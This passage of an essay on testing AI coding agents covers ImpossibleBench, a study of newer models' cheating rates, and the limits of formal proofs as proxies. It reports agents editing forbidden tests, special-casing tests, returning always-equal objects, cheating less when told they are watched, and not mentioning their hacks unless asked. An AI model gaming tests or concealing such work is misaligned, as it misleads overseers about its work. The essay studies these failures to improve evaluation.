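Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. No route is better than any other for getting cheese, so the mouse's wandering is no evidence about whether it wants cheese. Similarly, if an agent can't build a working database, its failure to build one is consistent with almost any aim.

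### Controls that separate the two

The most direct control is to let the agent choose between two finished databases instead of building one. Both have full visible scores, but one is the reference solution and the other is faulty. The faulty one should come from a different agent, in case the agent being tested favours its own work. After the agent submits one, the tester asks it which database handles combined queries. As with the leap-year patches, an agent that identifies the working database but submitted the other could probably tell them apart.

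A tester studying how agents build programs can keep the tests the same and change only the instructions, for example by adding that combined queries will decide whether the user accepts the work. If the hidden score rises sharply, the agent already had the skill, but it may have been trying to please the user before and misunderstood what the user wanted. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) warn in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt can change what a model believes when the experimenter meant to change something else. They recommend comparing closely related scenarios. For example, a dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may be misleading its owner on purpose or just repeating what has worked before. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation.

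A tester can also compare tasks that need the same skill but differ in what success requires. An interim report, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models* (2024), gives an example in which models had to maximise profit in a simulated business. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged more than five errors per run, mostly from exceeding its budget, which looks like inability. GPT-4o averaged fewer than one error and did well on most tasks, but did poorly when the most profitable choices were illegal or went against company values. Since it could find profitable choices in other tasks, a competing aim explains these failures better than inability does. The report suggests that GPT-4o's safety training was the cause.

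### Tests that no correct program can pass

Suppose a tester changes one of the four leap-year tests so that it passes only if the code answers "no" for 2024. The patch with the calendar rule now passes three tests. The patch with the list can still pass all four if its author changes one entry, but it then gives the wrong answer for 2024.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) applied this idea in *ImpossibleBench* by taking tasks from two existing coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and making the tests contradict each task's written specification. In the "one-off" version, they changed the expected answer in one test. In the "conflicting" version, they added a test that contradicted another, so that the same input had to give two different results. Any program that passes every test therefore violates the specification. They instructed the agent to follow the specification,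 and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

The programs that pass all of these tests form a matching class with no target in it, so none of them is a decoy in the strict sense. Decoys can still exist among programs that fail a test. For example, the patch with the calendar rule matches the original list, which is still wrong about 2028, because both fail only the altered test.

ImpossibleBench makes the proxy and the objective conflict instead of tie, like the game in which a mouse could head for the cheese or the corner. No agent can pass its tests honestly, so a pass can't come from a sincere attempt that fell short, as it can in SpecBench. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which are simpler and involve a single file. Some agents edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others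 wrote code that recognised a particular test, counted how often a test had called it, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything.

Ability still affects the results, but in the opposite direction from SpecBench. More capable models generally had higher pass rates on the impossible tasks. To pass, an agent must be both willing and able to get round the test, and one that tries and fails isn't counted as cheating. In SpecBench, more skill helps a sincere agent close the gap. Stronger models could therefore have the same aims in both benchmarks despite the opposite results.

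GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks was 92% under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one, although the wording did not significantly affect performance on the original tasks. The loosest prompt told agents to follow the specification *and* pass all the tests. These instructions contradict each other on the conflicting tasks, so an agent that passed may just have been following the instruction to pass the tests.

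Letting agents stop and flag the task for a person also helped. GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and OpenAI o3's fell from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

Ghosh (2026) used the LiveCodeBench tasks in *Truthgate* to test newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, compared with 2.8% for the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for the weaker Claude Haiku 5.5. Cheating therefore did not consistently rise or fall with model strength. Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions and repeated 60 one-off tasks.

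| Added sentence | Impossible tasks passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for tests | 1 |

Sonnet's success on the original tasks did not change, so the sentences affected what it chose to do, not how well it could program. The instruction about special cases may have worked by clarifying what the user wanted. That explanation fits "This session is recorded." less well because the sentence doesn't mention the tests, although Sonnet may have taken it as a hint that someone would object.

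Ghosh also found evidence that the agents knew what they had done. The three models produced 55 such passes in the main study, and each time the agent named the special case it had written when it had to write a final report. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52. In 16 of the 55 cases, the agent wrote the special case into its first version, before running any test, so cheating was not always a last resort after honest attempts had failed.

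### Proof instead of tests

SpecBench's hidden tests check only a sample of what a program has to do, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every input. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a program could pass both sets of tests and still break the specification, which would make it a decoy for a fully correct program.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and show that each will exit normally, without a crash, memory error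 or failed assertion. The proofs hold for inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer running Linux.

Suppose the public measure is whether a proof checker has accepted a proof that a program has some property. If the checker is *sound*, meaning it accepts only valid proofs, then every program with an accepted proof has the property, so none of them can be a decoy for another when the property is the hidden objective. Programs without an accepted proof may or may not have the property, so decoys can still exist among them. This doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because each proof concerns one program.

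Decoys can exist again if the objective includes anything the proof leaves out. A valid proof could show that neither leap-year patch ever crashes, but the list would still be wrong about 2028. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with faults of this kind, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave. These faults rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a database can return the wrong employees without ever crashing.

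Ruling out the list would require a proof that the patch gives the calendar's answer for every year. That proof needs a formal statement of the calendar rule, and the statement can be wrong or empty. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) distinguishes whether the checker accepts a proof written by a language model, whether the proof refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures what people wanted. For example, a model could define "correct" as a condition that is true of every number. The checker would then accept proofs that the patch and the list are both correct under that definition.

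The proof may also be about something other than the program. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, discuss a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 restated a piece of software in the formal language Lean and found real bugs. They point out that such a proof is about the restated version, which may differ from the original. Anthropic's 123-library project avoids that problem by working on the compiled code, but still relies on its model of the processor and operating system. Keles (2026) adds in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things when they call software "formally verified".

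*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports the length of the project's proofs in its title. Nobody is likely to read them, so users have to trust the checker. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this is safe even if an AI system writes nonsense, because the checker is a small, verified program that will reject any invalid proof.

A fault in the software surrounding Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, can still mislead people. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a bogus proof of the theorem that Lean displayed with blue check marks. The fault was in a function that extracts pieces of text, not in the kernel, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Because a check mark on the screen is only another public proxy, a tester should run the kernel separately and record its result.
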